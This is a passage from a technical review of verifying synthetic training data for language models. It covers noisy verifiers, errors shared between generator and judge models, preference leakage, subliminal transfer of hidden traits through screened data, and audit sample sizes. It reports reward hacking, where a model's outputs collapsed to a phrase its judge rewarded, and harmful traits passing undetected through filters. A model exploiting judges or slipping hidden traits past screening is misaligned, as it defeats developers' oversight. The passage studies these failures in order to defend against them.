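Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that the theorem treats mistakes as noise added to labels, whereas a real generator's mistakes depend on the input. In their model, which predicts a number instead of a class, filtering reduces random variation but adds the filter's bias. Performance changes smoothly with that bias, the filter's strictness and the amount of data. They also find that many rounds of training move the model towards what the filter treats as correct, whether or not it is correct.

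#### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a looser condition. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models what happens when training relies on unreliable verdicts, and finds that the policy model improves whenever φ is greater than ψ, whatever its starting error rate. The policy model drifts if φ and ψ are equal and gets worse if φ is smaller.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 examples are wrong. With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2, the filter keeps 90 of the 100 right examples and 180 of the 900 wrong ones. The classifier in the theorem still fails, because it follows the majority and most of the remaining examples are wrong. But the share of right answers has risen from 10% to 33%, so a model that merely reproduced those proportions would improve. Its next attempts would then give the filter more right answers to keep.

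In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how wrong verdicts affected Qwen3 8B as it learned to write short Python programs. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training favoured the attempts that passed more tests. The researchers reversed every test result for the whole group of attempts at a problem with a chosen probability.

Reversing up to 20% of groups left the average score, roughly the share of tests passed, within one percentage point of the error-free result of 0.890. The score fell by 2.0 points at 30% and much further at 40%. The losses could be larger than measured, because there were only 90 test problems. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

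Reversing every verdict in a group pushes the model in the opposite direction. If this happens with probability e, the average push is 1 − 2e times the error-free one, so at 30% it is 40% as strong but still in the right direction. Errors in separate verdicts did more damage. When the researchers reversed 10% of individual test results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.854. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

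Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that training was less tolerant of errors. In one, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, researchers replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's own typical mistakes. Average maths accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was, with no sudden drop when half was wrong.

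Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a judge makes matters more than how often it makes one. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to produce whatever a judge tends to accept wrongly. In one experiment, 94% of a model's outputs shrank to the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to reward. A model can't search for such weaknesses when the judge screens a finished batch only once.

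### Testing the theorem on real tasks

#### Eigenvalues

Feng and colleagues first trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the eigenvalues of a matrix. These numbers describe how the matrix stretches space. A program can compute them, so the researchers could check every prediction. They trained the model on 200,000 examples and counted a prediction as right if its error was below 1%.

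When the model produced 50 candidates for each matrix, the best one was right 60.4% of the time. The candidate the model gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time, slightly less than when it produced a single candidate (20.2%). The model could often produce a good answer, but its probabilities did not identify it.

The researchers then trained new models on the first model's single predictions, using filters that kept every correct prediction and a chosen share of the wrong ones. Without filtering, even 10 million examples produced a worse model than the original. Accuracy rose as the filter improved, and a perfect filter nearly doubled it.

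The new model overtook the original when p⋆ reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that passes 54% of wrong predictions. Feng and colleagues see this as the turning point that the theorem predicts, but the result fits the theorem only loosely. The original model was wrong about 80% of the time, so about two-thirds of the predictions this filter kept would have been wrong, and by the theorem it should have failed. The wrong predictions probably helped because many were near misses. Nearly half of the original model's predictions had an error between 1% and 2%, which is far from the opposite of the truth.

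Whether filtered data are good enough also depends on the model that learns from them. In another test with a 2% error limit, the researchers trained several models on the best of 50 candidates for each matrix. This raised the original model's accuracy from 66% to 74.1% but lowered a better model's accuracy from 93% to 87.3%. Just over 90% of the best candidates were right, so the better model learned from data less accurate than its own answers.

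#### News summaries

For a more typical language task, the team trained Llama-2-7B on one-eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the researchers trained fresh copies of Llama-2 on selected summaries. They compared several ways of selecting:

| Selection method | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | Most words in common with the professional summary | Best in every comparison |
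| Llama-2 itself | Summaries that Llama-2 found most probable | Better than the original model |
| Llama-3 | Summaries that Llama-3 found most probable | About the same as random selection |

When the filter had perfect information, training on the best eighth of the generated summaries gave better results than training on all the professionally written ones. Surprisingly, Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was worse at selecting them. The filters' measured breakdown points, adapted to scores instead of right-or-wrong labels, predicted this ranking of the filters.

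### Why a stronger model may select worse

A filter's value depends on its φ and ψ for a particular generator's output, and a model's score on its own work measures neither. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 chose summaries that were easy to learn from, while Llama-3's preferences were less related to differences in quality among Llama-2's summaries. Self-selection also had an advantage it lacked in the eigenvalue task, because Llama-2 was choosing among articles as well as summaries, and most of the articles were new to it.

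The selection rule probably mattered too. The researchers scored summaries by the probability Llama-3 assigned to them, rather than by asking it whether they were accurate, and this favors text that resembles Llama-3's own writing. The result is therefore more a reason to avoid selecting by probability than a reason to let models select their own data.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) reports a different result for explicit judgments. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the illustration with 1,000 examples, the gain is 84% minus 54%, or 30 points. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in a different model family, partly because judges tended to accept mistakes that resembled their own.

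Judges also find it harder to catch wrong answers from stronger generators. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models built consistent arguments on an early mistake. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers, screening would reduce a 10% error rate to 3.6% for Llama-3.1-8B but only to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B.

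A better judge did not always solve this. For strong generators, and for very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o improved accuracy only slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. Before training, developers can check whether a better judge would help by running each candidate filter on a few hundred generated examples with known answers and comparing the filters' ψ/φ ratios.

### Is judging easier than producing?

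Screening with a model assumes that the model can recognise a good answer more reliably than the generator can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement in average answer quality from filtering by a judge's scores. On maths problems, the gap was larger with stronger judges and smaller with stronger generators. The smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers, even though they solved some of the problems.

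#### Problems with a quick check

For some problems, checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. A Sudoku solver may have to try many possibilities, but anyone can check a completed grid. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an extreme case. A model with about a billion parameters was trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It accurately distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones but could not produce a single correct one.

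Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles, and school and competition maths. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication because the judge had no shortcut there. Even in maths, judges often re-solve the problem instead of looking for a quick check. Zhou and colleagues examined cases where judges rejected correct answers to hard problems, and found that in 39.1% of them the judge had made a mistake in its own solution.

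Proof checkers and software tests make judging automatic, but they check only what someone has specified. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Tests can also miss bugs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, in which for 28.5% of sampled tasks an automated attacker found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests.

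Weak tests can still be good enough for training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with tests that accepted some wrong programs, and the share of such programs did not grow during training. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a limited set of tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

#### Facts without sources

Checking a fact from memory requires much the same knowledge as recalling it. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on science and general knowledge questions, and Song and colleagues found that most models could not improve their answers to factual questions by judging them.

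Recognition can still be easier than recall for language models, as it is for people. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, and as they learned other things, they kept the ability to confirm it longer than the ability to state it.

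OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed the same gap on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When Davidson and colleagues proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Filtering at these rates would reduce the error rate from 50% to 13%. A model screening its own answers would probably do worse, because the researchers made up the wrong scores in this test, and a model's own mistakes are likely to seem more plausible to it.

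The gap between recalling and recognizing facts disappears when a model has seen too little about a subject. Models could neither recall nor recognize lottery numbers from the early 2000s. After the open models learned a new answer to replace an old one, they stated only the new answer but still confirmed both, so a screening model may accept an outdated answer. More reasoning did not improve overall accuracy at recalling or checking facts, which supports giving the screening model a source to check against.

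#### Open-ended writing

A reader can recognise a good story without being able to write one, and a model may be able to do the same. But φ and ψ have no clear meaning for a story unless developers decide whose judgment counts as correct. They usually do this with a scoring guide, which can be wrong.

Gupta and Joshi report that the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56%, little better than guessing, to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. In another study, models learned from scores that a strong judge gave using a scoring guide. Judges that did not see the guide preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the guide well, but the guide omitted much of what made a response good.

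## Faults that the generator and the screening model share

A screening model's wrong-pass rate depends on where the mistakes come from. A model that accepts only 10% of false statements from many sources in testing may still accept a far higher share of the policy model's mistakes, because language models learn from much the same text and often get the same things wrong.

### How often two models miss the same error

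Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for two models both accepting the same false claim. Neither model objects, so nothing alerts the developers. The rate of false agreement is

$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho \cdot \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) \cdot p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second model accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the models tend to accept the same false claims. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes.

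Suppose the policy model accepts 20% of false claims and the screening model accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 2% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the overlap grows by the correlation times the two standard deviations, 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 3.6 percentage points, for a total of 5.6%. The total can't exceed 10%, because the screening model accepts only 10% of false claims.

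The screening model is meant to catch the claims that the policy model gets wrong, so its wrong-pass rate is measured on those claims, as FA divided by p₁. The table also gives the residual error rate, assuming that 20% of the generated examples are wrong and the filter passes 90% of the right ones.

| Overlap between errors | False agreement | Policy model's mistakes that pass | Residual error rate |
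|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 5.6% | 28% | 7.2% |
| Greatest possible | 10% | 50% | 12.2% |

The screening model is equally accurate in all three rows. A developer who knew only its 10% error rate would expect 2.7% of the filtered data to be wrong, but the true figure could be more than four times as high.

### Does a different model family help?

Developers often choose a screening model from a different family (a line of related models from one developer), hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same claims from five datasets.

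For this comparison, the researchers read the verdicts with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true claims and the average for false ones. A logistic probe uses a standard statistical method to find the line that best separates the two.

| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
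|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes. But false agreement fell by less than one percentage point with the mass-mean probe and rose slightly with the logistic one. False agreement varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

The formula shows that about half of the false agreement came from the models' individual error rates, which changing the family does not reduce. This is why the lower correlation made so little difference. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the other three. With the mass-mean probe, the correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the chance term rose from 4.9% to 5.1%.

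A small loss of accuracy can therefore cancel the benefit of lower correlation. In the earlier example, with error rates of 20% and 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 6.3% to 5.1%. But if the screening model from the other family accepts 15% of false claims instead of 10%, false agreement rises to 6.7%, which is worse than with the first screening model.

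These results may understate the problem in a real pipeline. The models judged fixed claims, whereas a screening model reads the policy model's own output, where Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated. False agreement was also higher with the models' yes-or-no answers (13.3%) than with the mass-mean probes (9.1%), even after the answers were adjusted to accept the same share of claims. The probes did better because they were more accurate, although their errors were no less correlated.

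Lu and colleagues' results support the usual advice more strongly. They had 37 models judge generated answers and found that judges from a different family brought the largest gains. Their experiment is closer to actual screening than the tests on fixed claims, so using a different family may help more than those tests suggest.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company chose the same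 wrong answers more often than others, but accurate models also did so often when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show.

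Better models can still produce less false agreement overall, because they make fewer mistakes. If the error rates in the example halve, to 10% and 5%, while the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5, false agreement falls from 5.6% to 3.8%. But the screening model then misses 38% of the policy model's mistakes, up from 28%.

Some of the measured overlap comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered "incorrectly". On one of them, all 37 chose the same answer, and the paper traces such agreement to flaws in the test. Bad answer keys cannot explain all of the overlap, however, because Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between models' written verdicts on simple statements with almost no labelling errors.

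#### Adding more judges

If one screening model shares too many of the policy model's mistakes, developers might add several others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

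$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 2.6 independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Developers who can identify the most accurate judge may therefore gain nothing from a majority vote.

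Keeping only the items on which all nine judges agree improves accuracy but sets aside about two-thirds of the items. The judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge on the full set. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items they agreed on.

The task relies on fine distinctions in meaning, on which people also disagree, so these error rates would not apply to school maths. But the lack of independence extended to choosing the better of two responses, where the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges. Human annotators were more independent on the sentence tasks, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which is one reason to include people in the checking.

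#### Measuring shared errors directly

A screening model from another family is a reasonable default if it is about as accurate as the alternatives, but a poor choice if it is clearly less accurate. Family is only weak evidence of whether two particular models share errors. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and shared errors on data like those the models will see in use. The earlier test on generated examples with known answers measures both, because the wrong examples are the policy model's own mistakes.

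Where no answers are known, developers can still estimate a minimum for false agreement by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims contradict each other. The check misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since those answers are consistent. On four datasets, it caught 30 to 78% of the false agreement between written verdicts, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes".

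### When the screening model also judges the result

Models also share preferences. Earlier studies found that a model used as a judge tends to favour its own writing (self-preference). Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. In their experiment, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, which needed no judge, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

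The preference can also reach a third model through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the resulting models against one another.

The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess and the equivalent figure for Gemini and its own student.

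The GPT-4o and Gemini pair favoured their own students, with scores of 23.6% for one student model and 27.9% for the other. The Llama and Gemini pair also favoured their own students, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost no such preference, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the data | Leakage score |
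|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

Style seems to explain much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses, but 82% of the time a small classifier could tell which of the three large models had trained a student. When another model rewrote the responses to remove differences in style, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Maths questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage.

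These students learned from text that the judge had written, as in distillation. Accept-or-reject screening leaves the writing to the policy model, so leakage should be weaker. In the closest experiment, a student wrote two responses to each prompt and the large model only chose the better one. Training on those choices gave a score of 5.2%. Leakage from correction is probably in between, because correction adds some of the screening model's own text.

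#### What this does to a pipeline's test results

If developers use the screening model to test whether filtering has improved the policy model, the score may rise because the policy model has adopted a style that the screening model scores highly. The risk is greater when developers compare two screening models by training a copy of the policy model on each one's selection and then using one of the two to grade both copies. The copy trained on the grader's own selection has an advantage that may be unrelated to quality.

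The screening model has already accepted every wrong example in the filtered data, so it will catch few of them if it reads the data again with the same instructions. The policy model then learns from these examples and makes more of the kinds of mistakes that the screening model overlooks. Kim and colleagues found that judges without an answer key overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and the policy model is usually weaker than the screening model.

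Developers can avoid most of this by testing with answer keys where they exist, and with people or an unrelated judge elsewhere. If only a related judge is available, comparing its verdicts with human ones can help. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on comparisons that people had already judged, each including a response from a model trained on data from GPT-4's family. GPT-4's wrong verdicts favoured the related model by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced this to 7.3 points, but telling it to avoid bias did not help.

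### Traits that pass through clean data

Developers can check answers for errors and measure differences in style, but some traits can pass from one model to another through data in which neither people nor models find any sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for a particular animal, had it produce unrelated material, and removed anything that referred to the preference. They then trained an unaltered copy of the original model on what remained. Copies trained on data from a model that preferred owls chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. More serious traits, including broadly harmful behaviour, passed to copies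 in the same way.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether screening would stop the effect in ordinary prose. A version of GPT-4.1 nano that favoured one animal reworded sentences about other subjects. A second model rejected any rewording that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A third model later rejected only about 2% of the sentences that had passed.

Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on the accepted sentences, named dolphins 19 points and eagles 11 points more often than a copy trained on sentences from a neutral model. For three other animals, the increase was less than four points, and for one of them it could have been chance. Training on sentences that criticised dolphins also made the model name them more often, by 18 points. The filters worked as intended, since the accepted sentences kept their meaning, but they did not stop the preference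 from being passed on because it did not depend on what the sentences meant.

#### Why a shared base model matters

The effect appears mainly when the two models started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) proposes that a trait slightly changes everything a model writes, through accidental connections in its parameters. These changes have no meaning, but a student with the same connections can acquire the trait by learning to reproduce the changes. They would be only noise to an unrelated model.

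*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a mathematical result from Cloud and colleagues that supports this. If student and teacher start with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

When a policy model writes its own training data, the generator and the student share a base model. If they are the same model, the student already has the generator's traits, and the data can only preserve or strengthen them. The risk is greater when developers use a finished model to write data for a fresh copy of its base, as Yu and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Hidden quirks from the finished model's earlier training could then reach the new model even if every example passed screening.

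The screening model could also be a source of shared faults. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a student could pick up a judge's preference from the judge's scores alone. The effects were small and appeared in only some conditions. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Their judges scored text by the probability they assigned it, so the results may not apply to verdicts on whether an answer is correct. The results still give developers a reason to prefer a screening model from another family, separate from any reduction in shared errors.

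#### How robust the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the danger is limited. In their experiments with open models, transmission depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a few added parameters. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead, and it usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing.

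Later results partly agree. Egan and colleagues found transmission with all ten kinds of task they tried, but they used LoRA throughout. On two reasoning tasks, the preference was weak until they made the test questions resemble the training format. Transmission also varied by animal. When the teacher's data was news summaries, a preference for whales passed almost completely, while one for giraffes did not pass at all. Cloud and colleagues' strongest results came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether those results depend on LoRA too.

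#### Looking for traits that nobody can see

Since the text gives no clue to the teacher's preference, researchers have looked for signs of it inside the models. Hadley and Gultepe examined how the original model reacts to the data before any training. They found no sign of the preference in its internal activity. They did find signs in the parameter changes that the data would cause, but only when they had created the preference by altering the teacher's internal activity, not when they had used written instructions.

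*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) reports a check that predicted the transmission of traits almost perfectly before training, but only in a controlled setting where transmission depended on shared starting parameters. In pretrained language models, some traits passed through relationships between words that different models have in common, and the check did not apply. There, Madl found it more useful to look for the trait after training and then remove it.

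Most defences also require developers to know which trait they are looking for, but the method of Egan and colleagues does not. They have one teacher write data for several different tasks, train a separate copy of the base model on each set, and compare how the parameters change. A skill such as arithmetic should change the parameters a lot for some tasks and little for others, whereas a trait of the teacher should cause much the same change for every task.

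The method gives each direction of change a weight equal to its average size divided by its variance. Suppose three training runs move the parameters by 9, 1 and 5 units in one direction, and by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in another. The first direction has a larger average, but its weight is about 0.5, while the second has a weight of 150. The second is therefore much more likely to be the trait.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences. Removing the direction they found suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. When they amplified the direction, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the hidden trait.

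They tested only one model, and the teacher had the same instructions for every task, which made the trait unusually consistent. The method also returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so someone has to examine the altered model and decide what has changed. Gisler and colleagues suggest the simpler precautions of recording which model wrote each example and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

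## What human spot review can and cannot establish

In Kohli's tests, people's errors overlapped less than those of judge models. But people can read only a small part of a large collection, so the value of their review depends on which examples they read.

| Purpose | Examples to read | What developers get |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the residual error rate | A random sample of accepted examples | A rate with a margin of error |
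| Calibrate the screening model | Accepted and rejected examples | Its pass rates, and better instructions for it |
| Find faults that a rule can remove | The wrong examples from earlier samples | A rule that runs on the whole collection |
| Settle disputed cases | Examples on which models disagree | A decision on each one |

Reviewing a random sample of the data gives an estimate of its error rate but removes few of the errors. If 5% of 10,000 accepted examples are wrong, a reviewer who reads 300 will find about 15 of the 500 errors. Deleting those 15 lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.9%.

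### How many examples to read

Suppose a share p of the accepted examples is wrong. If a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no errors turn up, developers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest error rate still possible is therefore

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses the exact form of this bound to audit filters. That form gives the sample sizes in the middle column below. The last column applies the same reasoning to a sample with one error.

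| Error rate to certify | Sample size, no errors allowed | Sample size, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the collection. A sample of 299 in which reviewers find no errors supports the same conclusion about 10,000 examples as about a million, although a 1% error rate in a million examples still means 10,000 wrong ones.

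Good data often fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a random sample of 299 contains at least one error 78% of the time, so one error in the sample does not mean the rate is above 1%. Developers also have to choose the sample size in advance. If they find one error in a planned sample of 299 and then read another 174 to qualify under the last column, they get two chances to pass, which raises the risk of approving bad data above 5%.

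When a sample contains several errors, an interval is more useful than a pass or fail. Five errors in 100 examples are compatible with a true error rate from 1.6% to 11.3%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many examples.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that developers cannot certify a filter with the labels they used to design it, a condition that is easy to break. If developers read 299 examples, find three errors and rewrite the screening model's instructions to prevent them, the new filter will look good on those examples whether or not it has improved elsewhere, so they need a fresh sample to test it.

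### Faults that a random sample misses

An overall error rate counts a misspelt name the same as a dangerous medicine dose. If one example in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 examples. A collection can therefore pass the 1% test and still teach the policy model something harmful.

Stratified sampling, in which developers divide the collection into groups and sample each one separately, makes such faults easier to find. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are rounding problems, and 40 of those have wrong answers. A random sample of 300 will contain about three rounding problems, one with a wrong answer, and the reviewer will probably treat it as an isolated slip. A reviewer who reads 30 rounding problems will find about 12 wrong answers and see the pattern. This works only if someone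 thought to make rounding problems a group.

To get an error rate for the whole collection, developers weight each group's rate by its size:

$$e = \sum_j w_j e_j$$

where wⱼ is the share of the collection in group j and eⱼ is the error rate in the sample from that group.

Reading many examples from small groups helps find faults but makes the overall estimate less precise. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, after grouping the answers by the model's reported confidence. With 200 checked answers, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points. Taking the same number from every group gave 4.56 points, worse than the roughly 2.8 points expected from a random sample without groups. Most answers fell into a few large groups,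 so equal sampling put too many of the checks into the small ones.

Adaptive sampling uses the results so far to decide what people should read next. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) send people more of the examples whose human label is hard to predict from judge models' verdicts. Every example keeps some chance of selection, and the calculation corrects for unequal chances, so the label of an example with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times as much as the label of one certain to be selected.

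On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots' responses, Gao and colleagues' method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. An ordinary random sample of about 385 labels would give a 95% interval of the same width, but only if developers fixed the sample size beforehand. Gao and colleagues' interval remains valid however often developers look at the results and whenever they stop.

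### Reading what the filter rejected

Accepted examples contain no information about good examples that the filter rejected. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing two collections with identical accepted examples. The filter rejected only bad examples in one collection and only good examples in the other, so a reviewer who reads only accepted examples cannot distinguish them.

By reviewing samples of both accepted and rejected examples, developers can estimate how often the filter passes right examples and how often it passes wrong ones. Suppose a filter accepts 6,000 of 10,000 examples, and reviewers find that 10% of the accepted sample is wrong and 30% of the rejected sample is right. The whole collection then contains an estimated 6,600 right examples, of which the filter accepted 5,400 (82%), and 3,400 wrong ones, of which it accepted 600 (18%).

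| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,400 | 600 |
| Rejected | 1,200 | 2,800 |

The filter passes 5,400 of the 6,600 correct examples, a correct-pass rate of 82%, and 600 of the 3,400 wrong ones, a wrong-pass rate of 18%. Reviewers can also read the rejected examples to see whether the filter discards mostly difficult ones, as a judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey did.

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write competitive programming tasks, solutions and tests, then discarded about 37% of the tasks because GPT-5 failed every test. They reasoned that a task is probably ambiguous or incomplete if such a strong model fails it completely. That is plausible, but some of the discarded tasks may just have been hard, and the human audit could not check this because it covered only the training set.

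### What four audits found

#### X-Coder

Wu and colleagues set each test's expected output by majority vote among several candidate programs, then checked 150 random tasks by hand. They judged 90.0% of the tasks well defined, but found that 12.7% of the chosen solutions and 12.7% of the test labels were wrong. In a sample of this size, 12.7% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 8 to 19%.

Nearly all of the wrong labels (94%) came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying a standard format for input and output, which left their tests with an empty expected output. A program can easily detect this, so the researchers added a rule that rejects such tasks. If the rule works as intended, fewer than 1% of the tasks should still have wrong labels. But one remaining error in 150 tasks is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and the researchers based the rule on these same tasks,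 so only a fresh sample could confirm the improvement.

Before the audit, Wu and colleagues tried their method on 500 existing tasks with reliable tests and reported an error rate of 7.85%, the average share of tests that a chosen solution failed. Of those solutions, 15% failed at least one test. The audit marked each solution either right or wrong, so its error rate is comparable to the 15%, and the two are close.

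#### QUEST

Reviewers for Xie and colleagues read 100 objective and 100 open-ended tasks from the final training data for web-search agents. Some objective tasks took more than an hour each to review, because one task could have over 100 conditions and 2,000 lines of checking code. All 100 final answers to the objective tasks were correct, but three checking programs were faulty, one question omitted a required condition, and one scoring guide had a specific answer written into it. Among the open-ended tasks, two were too vague, four had flawed scoring guides, and two had flawed reports.

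Four graduate students had earlier reviewed 50 checking programs and found two that would not run and six that applied the scoring guide wrongly. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to later filtering, which removed many poor examples before the final audit.

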